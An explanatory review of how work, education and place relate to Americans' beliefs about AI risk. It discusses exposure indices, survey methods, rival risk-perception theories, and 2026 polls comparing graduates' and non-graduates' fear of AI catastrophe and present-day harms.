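# Work, Education and Place as Predictors of Beliefs About Advanced AI Risk

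## What is being measured: closeness to AI and worry about it

People disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, and social scientists have tried to explain part of this disagreement by how close people are to the technology. Some people build AI systems, while others use them at work, hold jobs the systems might take over, or live near the companies that make them or the buildings that house them. Pollsters and academics, most of them American or British, study how these differences, and differences in education, relate to people's answers to questions about AI's dangers. The results matter for policy because an engineer, an office clerk and a farmer may want a government to protect them from quite different things. The results are also easy to misread, because "exposure" and "worry" each cover several things that don't necessarily occur together.

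### Four kinds of closeness

Occupational exposure is how much a person's work involves building AI, using it, or doing tasks that it could do. Geographic exposure is how much contact a person has with AI firms, users or infrastructure because of where they live.

Builders are the small group of researchers and engineers who design and train AI systems. A programmer at a bank who writes code with an AI assistant is a user, but a poll that sorts people by industry or job title can easily put users and builders in the same group.

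Use at work is far more common, but the share of users depends on how often someone must use AI to count as one. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of US employees used AI daily in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44% in the technology sector and 29% in finance, compared with 8% to 17% in most other industries.

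A job can also be given an exposure score, which is a researcher's estimate of the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not the worker uses AI. These scores usually start from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks some 900 occupations into tasks. The standard ratings, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, give a task 1 if a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. To score an occupation, a researcher multiplies each task's rating by its share of working time and adds up the results. For example, if a clerk spends 50% of the week on tasks rated 1, 30% on tasks rated 0.5 and 20% on tasks rated 0, the job scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

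The 0.5 weight is a convention. The same clerk scores 0.50 if software that nobody has built yet gets no credit, and 0.80 if it gets full credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the index with seven newer AI models as raters and found that their main version counted more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings depending on this choice. They point out that no data can settle it, because it is a judgement about how much unrealised potential should count today.

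Exposure scores are only loosely related to actual use of AI. *Labor market impacts*, a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, put the theoretical exposure of computer and mathematical jobs at 94% of tasks, while observed work with Claude covered 33%. The 33% leaves out work done with other companies' models. A survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries avoids this problem because interviewers asked people whether they used AI at work. Using that survey, *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth of jobs used AI, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. The interviews date from 2024, and use has grown since.

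Some newer indices combine the theoretical ratings with records of use, which makes them harder to interpret. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that these indices cannot serve as independent evidence of how many people have adopted AI, because they already include the theoretical ratings.

Geographic exposure to AI can mean living near a tech hub or near a data centre. A tech hub is a region where AI and software firms cluster, such as the San Francisco Bay Area. Data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, are often elsewhere. Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, counted more than 3,000 in operation, 87% of them in urban areas, and more than 1,500 planned, 67% of them in rural areas. They found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a working data centre. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national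 despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) gives 8% in its headline and 38% in its text, so any figure for people living "near" a data centre needs to specify the distance.

Four invented people show how far the measures can come apart.

| Person | Builds AI | Uses AI at work | Exposure score | Geographic exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer at an AI company in San Francisco | Yes | Daily | High | High (firms) |
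| Office clerk in a small town | No | Never | High | Low |
| Farmer beside a new data centre | No | Never | Low | High (infrastructure) |
| Bartender in San Francisco | No | Never | Low | High (firms) |

A clerk whose job is highly exposed to AI may never use it at work. Anthropic puts the theoretical exposure of office and administrative work at 90% of tasks, yet Gallup found in late 2025 that 49% of US workers never used AI in their role. Similarly, a farmer who worries about AI may be thinking of electricity bills rather than the risks of advanced AI. Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey of about 1,000 Americans in which rural residents were the most concerned about data centres, chiefly over power costs, farmland and water.

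### Two kinds of worry

Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Present-day harms are those AI already causes or is close to causing, such as fraud, misinformation, bias, privacy loss and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments in which 10,800 participants were much more concerned about present-day harms than about catastrophic risk.

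Job loss belongs with present-day harms, although pollsters often ask about it decades ahead. Someone who expects AI to replace most workers within twenty years is making a bold forecast about AI's abilities, but the fear they are expressing is for livelihoods, and researchers should not count it as a fear of extinction.

Loss of human control is harder to classify because the phrase can bring to mind either a catastrophe, such as permanently losing control of very capable systems, or a nuisance, such as a chatbot ignoring an instruction. Experts also classify it inconsistently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, put it under malfunctions, along with ordinary unreliability, and put labour market effects under systemic risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026)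 puts it under catastrophic and existential risks. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys, lists loss of control with job displacement and privacy as a leading public concern, and existential risk as a separate, less common one.

Some questionnaires combine different worries about AI into one measure. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) keeps loss of control and the replacement of workers in separate groups of questions, so a reader can tell the answers apart. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, uses a single "concerns about AI" scale of eight items, including a threat to one's job, scam calls and an AI robot that recommends cancer treatment. People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others, which is a fair statistical reason to average them, but the average doesn't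 show which danger a respondent had in mind. The exact wording of a question matters even more when the subject is extinction.

### How to read a survey

Pollsters want a representative sample, meaning one that resembles the whole population. The best way to get one is to pick people at random, so that everybody has a known chance of selection. Many of those people never answer, and those who do are not typical, so pollsters weight the replies. Suppose graduates make up 35% of adults but 50% of respondents. Each graduate's answer then counts as 0.7 of a reply (35/50) and each non-graduate's as 1.3 (65/50). Gallup weights its worker surveys by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. Weighting cannot correct for differences the pollster didn't include. If people with strong feelings about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, the results will be misleading even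 if the sample has the right mix of ages and degrees.

Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the population by luck. The margin of error is the range around a survey figure within which sampling chance alone could move it, usually at 95% confidence. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually quote it for p = 0.5. With 1,600 respondents, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,600) = 1.96 × 0.0125 = 0.0245, or about 2.5 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 300 in the same poll, such as daily AI users, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/300) = 0.057, or 5.7 points.

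Comparisons between two subgroups are less precise still, because both figures can be off. If each group has 300 members and a margin of error of 5.7 points, the margin on the gap between them is √(5.7² + 5.7²), or about 8 points. So if 50% of daily users and 44% of non-users say they are worried, chance could have produced the whole difference. Much of the evidence on closeness to AI consists of gaps of about 6 points between groups of about 300 people.

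Published margins of error tend to be a little wider than the formula gives. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports ±1.8 points for 3,488 adults, where the formula gives ±1.7. The difference comes from weighting, which counts some answers more than others and so makes the estimates less precise, as a smaller sample would. Published margins do not include errors caused by badly worded questions or by kinds of people missing from the sample.

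A crosstab splits a poll's answers by group without adjusting for other differences between the groups. A regression estimates the link between two things while holding others fixed. Henseke's European study shows how much this adjustment can change a result. With adjustment only for country, age, sex and foreign birth, workers in occupations one standard deviation higher on the exposure score (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) were 10.1 points more likely to use AI. The figure fell to 6.6 points when Henseke added education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 when workplace size, employment status and industry were also included. So about half of the original link reflected who holds exposed jobs and where they work. Henseke's result is about using AI, not fearing it, but a crosstab of fear by occupation would also fail to separate occupation from these other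 differences.

Researchers can also adjust for too much. AI companies pay well, and a comfortable income might be one reason their staff feel calm about losing work. If so, holding income fixed would remove part of the effect being studied.

### Why closeness and worry may go together

Suppose a poll finds that people who use AI at work worry less about it. Using AI may have reduced their worry, or people who were never worried may have started using it while their worried colleagues avoided it. The second explanation is selection, the tendency of people with certain views to choose a particular job, tool or place. Selection can look like an effect of that job, tool or place. It can also make a group more worried, since someone who fears a catastrophe may join an AI company to work on preventing one.

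The remaining possibility is that a third factor shapes both closeness and worry. Anthropic compared the quarter of US workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30% who had none. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average, were 16 percentage points more likely to be female, and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Pew Research Center's *Workers' views on the risk of AI to their jobs* (2023) found that graduates and workers with high incomes were more likely than others to expect workplace AI to help them more than it hurt them, while women were half as likely as men to expect this (11% against 22%). The high pay and the larger share of women in exposed jobs therefore bias a raw comparison in opposite directions, and separating their effects would take a regression. Party affiliation may also explain part of any gap in opinion between the Bay Area, which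 votes heavily Democratic, and the rural Midwest.

Age needs particular care because its link with concern about AI has changed. Younger workers use AI more, as Henseke notes from several studies. In 2024, 39% of American adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59% of those 65 and over. Age alone could therefore have made AI users look less worried than non-users in 2024. By 2026, the gap between the two age groups had shrunk from 20 points to 4.

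### Americans' concern since 2021

Those age figures come from the longest regular series on the subject. Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage who were more concerned than excited:

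| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after the release of ChatGPT. Pew changed the wording of the question slightly after 2021, but that does not explain the jump, because the 2022 survey already used the present wording and got almost the same result as the 2021 survey. Since 2023 the national figure has moved by a point or two a year, which is about what chance can produce.

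Although overall concern has stayed flat, it rose 13 points among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Most young adults say they use chatbots, so they are familiar with the technology.

The question does not specify what people are concerned about, so it measures a general mood and cannot separate fear of catastrophe from dislike of AI-written email. Pew's question about jobs is more specific, and the national figure for it has kept rising. In June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

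## What theories of risk perception predict

Most young American adults use chatbots, yet their concern about AI has grown. This fits poorly with the simplest theory of how people react to a new technology, which is that they fear what they don't understand. Researchers who studied nuclear power, climate change and automation have proposed several rival theories. Some predict that people close to AI will be calmer than everyone else, some that they will be more worried, and some that there will be no difference.

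### Ignorance and dread

According to the deficit model, the public fears a technology because it knows too little to judge the dangers correctly, and teaching people about the technology moves their opinion towards that of the experts. On this view, better physics lessons should reduce opposition to nuclear power. Scientists and policymakers have often explained public mistrust this way, but *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) calls the explanation flawed.

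Applied to AI, the model predicts that graduates, people who use AI at work and especially people who build it will worry less than others. This assumes that experts are calm, because strictly the model predicts only that education brings people closer to expert opinion. Climate scientists are more worried than the public, so learning about the climate should make people more concerned. AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk, so the model makes a clear prediction about it only in its cruder form, which assumes that knowledge always reduces worry.

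Attitudes to radiation don't fit the cruder form of the theory, that ignorance breeds fear. If it did, a public that knows little about radiation should fear all of it. Slovic (2012) reports in *The perception gap* that people in the United States and elsewhere see nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, but medical X-rays and radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas, as much lower ones. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power and waste as less risky than the public does, and X-rays and radon as more risky.

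People without formal qualifications can also know things that experts don't. After radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England, the sociologist Brian Wynne studied how scientists and the sheep farmers there dealt with each other. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argue that the farmers were experts by experience and should have taken part in the scientific discussion from early on. A clerk who has spent a year correcting an AI system's invoices may be in a similar position. Collins also argues, in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), that teaching people more science won't make them agree about global warming, because scientists know far more than the public and don't always agree either.

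Paul Slovic, a psychologist, attributes the radiation puzzle to the kind of danger involved. In his approach, the psychometric paradigm, researchers ask people to rate many hazards on several scales to find which qualities go with high perceived risk. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) presents such studies as a way to predict how the public will respond to a hazard. In one early study, experts, students and members of two clubs rated thirty activities and technologies on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. The experts' average ratings were similar to everyone else's, so experts who think nuclear power is fairly safe probably see the same alarming qualities but give them less weight.

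These qualities fall into two main clusters. Dread covers risks that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unfamiliarity covers those that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. An AI catastrophe would rate high on both, so it should frighten people more than fraud or lost jobs. Yet the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried much more about present-day harms. One possible reason is that many of them thought a catastrophe too unlikely to worry about. People can find extinction dreadful without expecting it, because a dread rating measures how bad a danger seems and not how likely they think it is.

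In Slovic's approach, closeness should matter through familiarity, choice and benefit. People accept a risk more readily if they benefit from it and trust those who manage it. A worker who uses a helpful chatbot every day should therefore worry less about present-day harms. But using it teaches them little about the future systems that a catastrophe would involve, so the theory makes no firm prediction about how users see catastrophic risk. Builders know the most advanced systems and chose to work on them, so they should be calmer about both present-day harms and catastrophe. Hub residents may benefit from the industry's jobs and taxes, whereas people in a village that never asked for a data centre put up with its drawbacks for little gain. However, the approach is better at comparing hazards than at explaining why two neighbours disagree about the same one.

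### Certainty and distance from the work

Harry Collins, who spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, used the phrase "distance lends enchantment" to sum up his finding that people further from scientific research tend to be more certain about it. Scientists in the middle of a dispute keep hearing their colleagues' counter-arguments, so they are slow to become certain. Collins and Evans give two reasons why scientists in other fields become certain sooner. First, these scientists learn about the research from journals, news reports and conversations, all of which leave out most of the doubts. Second, people who use scientific results often need a yes or a no. A government, for example, either imposes a carbon tax or doesn't, and once it has acted, the remaining doubts become harder to sustain.

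Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied nuclear missile guidance, extended the idea into what he called the certainty trough, in which people's uncertainty about a technology falls and then rises with their distance from where it is made. Uncertainty is high among the makers, who know what can go wrong. It is lowest among committed users one step away, who trust what the makers give them, and it rises again among outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise. In Collins's own version, uncertainty keeps falling with distance. He told Physics Today that the further people are from the scientific work, the more decisively right or wrong it looks to them.

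Both versions predict that people who build AI will be less certain than people who use it at work. O'Donovan and colleagues make the same prediction and claim that their survey of AI researchers supports it.

Someone who is unsure about AI risk can be more or less worried than someone who is certain. Suppose a pollster asks how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A user who is sure that AI is safe says 0%, a builder who isn't sure says 10%, and an opponent who is sure of disaster says 90%. The builder is more worried than the user and much less worried than the opponent. To test the theory, a pollster would have to ask people how confident they are in their answers as well as how worried they are.

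Lahsen found the certainty trough too simple to describe climate modelling, based on interviews and time spent with modellers. Makers and users were hard to tell apart, and the models were produced in several places at once. Modellers were also sometimes worse than users at spotting a model's shortcomings. AI has the same complications. For example, an engineer who adapts another company's model for a bank is both a maker and a user. "Distance" in the theory also means distance from the work, not geographic distance, so the theory makes no prediction about hub residents, rural residents or graduates as such.

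### One's own job and other people's

Political economists usually start from self-interest. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, describe what they call the risk-insurance framework. Contact with a technology first changes how secure workers think their jobs and incomes are. Those who feel less secure then want more protection from the state, such as unemployment benefits. The framework covers only livelihoods and makes no prediction about catastrophic risk.

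This idea has some support from research on earlier automation. In *Automation and the Welfare State*, Thewissen and Rueda (2016) used survey data from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012 and found that people whose jobs were more vulnerable to automation wanted more redistribution. Their theory predicts that this link should be stronger among richer people, because they have more to lose. If two workers each face a 10% chance of losing their job to a machine, the expected loss is $4,000 a year for one earning $40,000 and $12,000 for one earning $120,000. Jobs exposed to AI tend to pay well, so on this theory AI could create strong demand for protection among people who have not needed it before.

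Other evidence is mixed. Haslberger and colleagues note that most studies find that workers at risk from technology are more supportive of redistribution or benefits, but only a handful find them more supportive of retraining. Experiments have produced weaker results. In one, information about technological risks did not increase support for compensation but made people more willing to slow technological change. In a separate series, information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences. Some workers may also blame trade or immigration for losses that technology caused, in which case a real threat to their jobs would not show up as worry about AI.

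The risk-insurance account's prediction also depends on whether AI will replace a worker or make that worker more valuable. Computers took over much routine work but helped, or did not affect, people whose work was abstract or involved dealing with others. An exposure score can't separate these cases, because it counts tasks that AI could do together with tasks that it could speed up. Among people with high scores, the account therefore predicts worry in those who expect to be replaced and calm in those who expect to gain. A survey that averages the two groups might find no link between exposure and worry.

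People who feel safe in their own jobs may still worry about everyone else's. This worry about society or other people, rather than oneself, is called sociotropic concern. Pew's question about jobs over the next 20 years comes close to measuring it, because a surgeon who doesn't fear being replaced can still expect AI to leave fewer jobs in the country.

Haslberger and colleagues suggest how using AI might produce such concern. Someone who tries the technology and finds it useful feels more confident about their own prospects, but also sees how AI can hurt workers who, through no fault of their own, are less good with technology. This person would then like AI more and also want the government to do more for those it harms. In the researchers' experiment, people who used ChatGPT reacted in much this way. Several older studies found that people support social insurance more when the economy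 is doing badly, even if they still have work, although personal insecurity seems to be the stronger motive.

Both accounts predict that people who have seen what AI can do will want more social protection, so researchers can't use a poll about policy to distinguish between them. They need to ask separately about respondents' own jobs and other people's. If concern is sociotropic, a personal stake shouldn't matter, and graduates, hub residents and rural residents should be about equally worried about the country's jobs. Extinction would kill everyone, so researchers can't separate risk to the respondent from risk to others, and the sociotropic account doesn't predict who will think it likely.

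### Group loyalties and selection

Dan Kahan, a law professor, developed a theory called cultural cognition, in which people tend to adopt beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested it against a version of the deficit model. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and measured their values, knowledge of basic science and skill with numbers.

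Values made a large difference. People who favoured clear social ranks and little interference with individuals rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective action rated it at 7.4. The gap was larger among people who did well on the science and number questions, the opposite of what we would expect if it came from ignorance. As scores rose, concern rose slightly among those who favoured equality (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one) and fell slightly among those who favoured social ranks (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

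Kahan and colleagues propose that a person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate but can have a large effect on friendships. A refinery worker who worries about global warming may lose the goodwill of colleagues, and so may a professor on a liberal campus who dismisses it. In their account, people with more scientific knowledge are better at finding evidence for their group's view and explaining away the rest. They call this interpretation provisional and say it needs experimental tests. The correlations are also tiny. When squared, they imply that test scores can account for 0.6% of the differences in concern in the egalitarian group and 1.4% in the other. The result is therefore much better evidence that knowledge fails to close the gap between the groups than that it widens it.

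An average can hide this kind of division. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, found that people less worried about climate change answered an average of 12.6 of 22 science and numeracy questions correctly, against 12.3 for people more worried. Likewise, a table of concern about AI by education level could show no gap even if graduates were sharply divided.

The Cultural Cognition Project also points out that not every risk divides people in this way, and in 2024 Haslberger and colleagues judged that AI governance was not yet highly politicised. The theory predicts a split among graduates only if opinions about AI become a sign of which side someone is on. Builders, hub residents and rural residents should then also move towards the views of their colleagues and neighbours, whatever those views are.

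Selection alone can produce a large gap in worry between users and non-users. Suppose that half of 1,000 workers are worried about AI, and that 20% of the worried and 60% of the unworried start using it. There are now 400 users, of whom 100 are worried, and 600 non-users, of whom 400 are worried. A poll would find that 25% of users and 67% of non-users are worried, even though using AI had no effect on anyone's level of worry.

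Haslberger and colleagues cite survey evidence that workers who use information technology more often feel slightly less at risk from it. Selection could explain this finding just as well as a calming effect of use. Researchers can address this problem by randomly assigning AI use, as Haslberger and colleagues did with ChatGPT to test the risk-insurance account. But their participants were early adopters and may not have seen themselves as at risk to begin with.

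Self-selection should make users and builders less worried about present-day harms, since people who dislike AI can avoid using it or working on it. It should also make residents of technology hubs less worried if they moved there because they like technology. Fear of extinction gives people less reason to avoid a chatbot, because one person's refusal to use it would not reduce the risk. That fear could keep some people out of the AI industry and draw others in.

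### The predictions side by side

Each cell compares a group with the average adult, first on catastrophic risk and then on present-day harms. A dash means the theory makes no prediction. "By job" means more worry among people AI could replace and less among those it helps. The cultural cognition entries apply only if AI becomes politicised, and the psychometric entry for rural residents applies only near data centres.

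| Theory | AI builders | Workplace users | Graduates | Hub residents | Rural residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deficit model (crude form) | less / less | less / less | less / less | – / – | – / – |
| Psychometric paradigm | less / less | – / less | – / – | – / less | – / more |
| Certainty trough | less sure / less sure | surer / surer | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| Risk-insurance account | – / by job | – / by job | – / by job | – / – | – / – |
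| Sociotropic concern | – / more, for others | – / more, for others | – / same | – / same | – / same |
| Cultural cognition | like peers / like peers | – / – | split / split | like peers / like peers | like peers / like peers |
| Selection | either way / less | – / less | – / – | – / less | – / – |

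## National polls: education and fear of catastrophe

The crude deficit model assumes that ignorance breeds fear, which implies that graduates would worry less than other people about an AI catastrophe. Most national polls record education, but they are hard to use as a test because their results depend so much on the question. In 2026, the share of Americans who seemed to fear a catastrophe ranged from 27% to 73% across questions, and graduates and non-graduates answering the same question never differed by nearly that much.

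### What pollsters ask

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, in which 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The 27% comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), by the online magazine The Argument, and is the share who called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. The polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens around 1 April how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Its result fell between the other two, at 45%, with 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

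These figures are less contradictory than they look. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reasonably be concerned about it without calling it likely. A question about concern is also ambiguous, because some people will answer based on how probable they think extinction is and others based on how terrible it would be. The second group may report concern even if they think extinction is very unlikely.

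That explains why The Argument's figure is lower than the others, but Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked about concern and still got results 28 points apart. This is partly because YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it. Quinnipiac's interviewers offered four levels of concern, and only about 2% gave no answer. Excluding people who gave no opinion raises YouGov's figure to 54% (45/83) and Quinnipiac's to 74% (73/98), which leaves a 20-point gap. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" survival, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will end the human race. Its poll also followed a run of news about rogue AI agents, so some of the difference may be a real rise in worry since the spring. To separate the effect of wording from a rise in worry, a pollster would have to ask each version of the question to a random half of one sample.

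Answers vary less when the wording stays the same, by 10 points over three years in YouGov's polls. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. The figure was 36% among 1,110 adults in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and 45% in April 2026. People also don't answer such questions with strict logic. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, although anyone who fears that AI will do it should also fear that some technology will. The 4-point difference from the 45% for AI could be chance.

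Headline writers then add wording of their own. In mid-September 2026, several outlets reported what appears to be a single Politico poll. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Other headlines reported fear, as in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), or terror, as in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

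Advocacy groups that want stricter AI policy also run polls. One of them, the AI Policy Institute, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) names no outside funder. The poll did not ask about extinction, but 84% agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI systems and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. The statement combines two claims, so someone who doubts the risk but wants Congress to pay attention to it can't answer accurately. The institute presented three such statements without counter-arguments, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. When it gave arguments for and against a policy, support was between 55% and 71%. The policies were different, so these results aren't directly comparable, but people do tend to agree with a statement when they are given no reason to disagree.

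The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found in its own survey that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. The condition matters a lot, because most technologies sound dangerous without proper safeguards, and respondents may well expect that there will be some.

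### Expecting extinction without ranking it

Salience is how high people rank an issue among the issues they care about. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 27% thought extinction likely. Since 25% thought extinction likely without naming AI, only about 2% did both. About 4% named AI without thinking extinction likely, and about 69% did neither.

| Share of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
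| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Extinction not called likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

People who think AI will probably kill everyone are hardly more likely than others to put it at the top of their list. About 7% of them did so (2/27), compared with 5% of everyone else (4/73). If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be 27% of 6%, or 1.6%, which rounds to the 2% in the table. Because the figures come from rounded percentages, the true overlap could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%, so a modest link is possible but a strong one is not.

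The phrase "don't care" in the magazine's headline goes too far. Voters could choose only two issues, so someone worried about rent and health care could care a good deal about AI and still leave it out. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worries that it would take a crisis to change this. It is also possible that many people who say extinction is likely don't firmly believe it. A voter who first considers the question when a pollster asks it can easily answer "likely" and then forget about it.

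In the AI Policy Institute poll, 74% of voters thought AI would become a more important political issue (79% of graduates and 71% of non-graduates). The 8-point gap is borderline statistically significant for a sample of this size.

### Graduates and non-graduates

YouGov's April poll is the most useful for comparing education groups because it covered extinction and fifteen other harms in the same questionnaire. It had 387 graduates and 712 non-graduates. YouGov asked a random two-thirds of the sample about each of the fifteen other harms, so the table's rows for those harms are based on roughly 240 to 270 graduates and 450 to 500 non-graduates. The table gives the percentage who were very or somewhat concerned, first among everyone and then excluding those who were not sure.

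| Concern | Graduates | Non-graduates | Graduates with an opinion | Non-graduates with an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI ends the human race | 43 | 46 | 47 | 59 |
| Deepfakes | 90 | 76 | 93 | 92 |
| Loss of privacy | 90 | 76 | 94 | 89 |
| Political propaganda | 82 | 69 | 89 | 85 |
| Help for criminals | 82 | 61 | 89 | 80 |
| Reinforcing social biases | 70 | 63 | 79 | 81 |
| Replacement of human jobs | 76 | 76 | 81 | 84 |
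| Own job, hours or pay (workers only) | 37 | 34 | 40 | 39 |

The shares of graduates and non-graduates concerned about extinction differ by 3 points among all respondents, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 8 in a weighted sample like this. But graduates were much more likely to say that they were not concerned (48% against 32%), and fewer of them were unsure (10% against 22%). Among people who gave an opinion, non-graduates were 12 points more likely to be concerned, which is more than chance would usually produce.

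The right comparison depends on what "not sure" means, and YouGov didn't press the respondents who gave that answer. If they have never thought about extinction, they have no worry to count, and the 3-point gap is the better guide. If they are torn, or would lean towards worry when pressed, the 12-point gap is closer to the truth.

Present-day harms show a different pattern. Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to be concerned about fourteen of the fifteen harms, sometimes by a wide margin, and equally likely to be concerned about the replacement of human jobs. Most of this lead arises because more non-graduates were unsure. On deepfakes, for example, 17% of non-graduates and 3% of graduates gave no opinion, and the 14-point gap in concern almost disappears when these people are excluded. A real difference may remain on crime. For the other harms, the safest conclusion is that graduates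 worry at least as much as other people do, contrary to what the crude deficit model predicts. The sociotropic account predicts the tie on jobs.

Other polls asked about AI risk more generally and also show little difference by education. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of Wisconsin–Madison online survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. In that survey, 48.1% of people with a four-year degree thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 49.2% of people with some college education and 48.3% of those with a high school education or less. Respondents first read a description of AI that gave self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps and film recommendations as examples, so few of them are likely to have had extinction in mind.

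Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by phone in March, before Quinnipiac's September survey of almost the same title. It found 39% of graduates and 38% of non-graduates very concerned about AI, but did not specify what about AI concerned them. A larger gap appeared among those at least somewhat concerned, who made up 86% of graduates and 77% of non-graduates. In the AI Policy Institute's sample of 320 graduates and 687 non-graduates, 57% of graduates and 55% of non-graduates were more concerned than excited about AI, and 86% and 82% agreed with the double-barrelled statement about losing control. Both gaps in the institute's sample are small enough to be due to chance.

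Education therefore has no clear relationship with fear of catastrophe in these polls. The only sign that graduates might be less worried about extinction comes from a single survey, and it appears only when a fifth of the non-graduates are excluded.

### Where education does make a difference

Graduates expect more good from AI than non-graduates do. In YouGov's April poll, 42% of graduates and 25% of non-graduates thought its effects on society would be positive. Quinnipiac found in March that 43% of graduates and 31% of non-graduates were excited about AI. In the Wisconsin survey, 61% of people with a four-year degree and 39% of those with a high school education or less supported industry funding for AI research. Graduates were also slightly more likely to think that AI already was, or was likely to become, more intelligent than people, by 57% to 52% in the YouGov poll. Many graduates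 seem to think both that AI is risky and that it is worth having.

That combination would explain their answers about policy. The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters twice about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of both graduates and non-graduates chose the ban. When the alternative was compulsory safety measures, 13% of graduates and 25% of non-graduates chose it. Support for the ban therefore differed by 50 points among graduates and 38 among non-graduates depending on the alternative, while the largest gap between the two groups was 12 points. That gap is still too big to be chance, and it is one of the clearer differences by education in these polls.

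Among all voters, 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% chose it when the alternative was safety measures. When Quinnipiac gave adults four options in September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Any figure for public support for a halt should come with the other options people were given.

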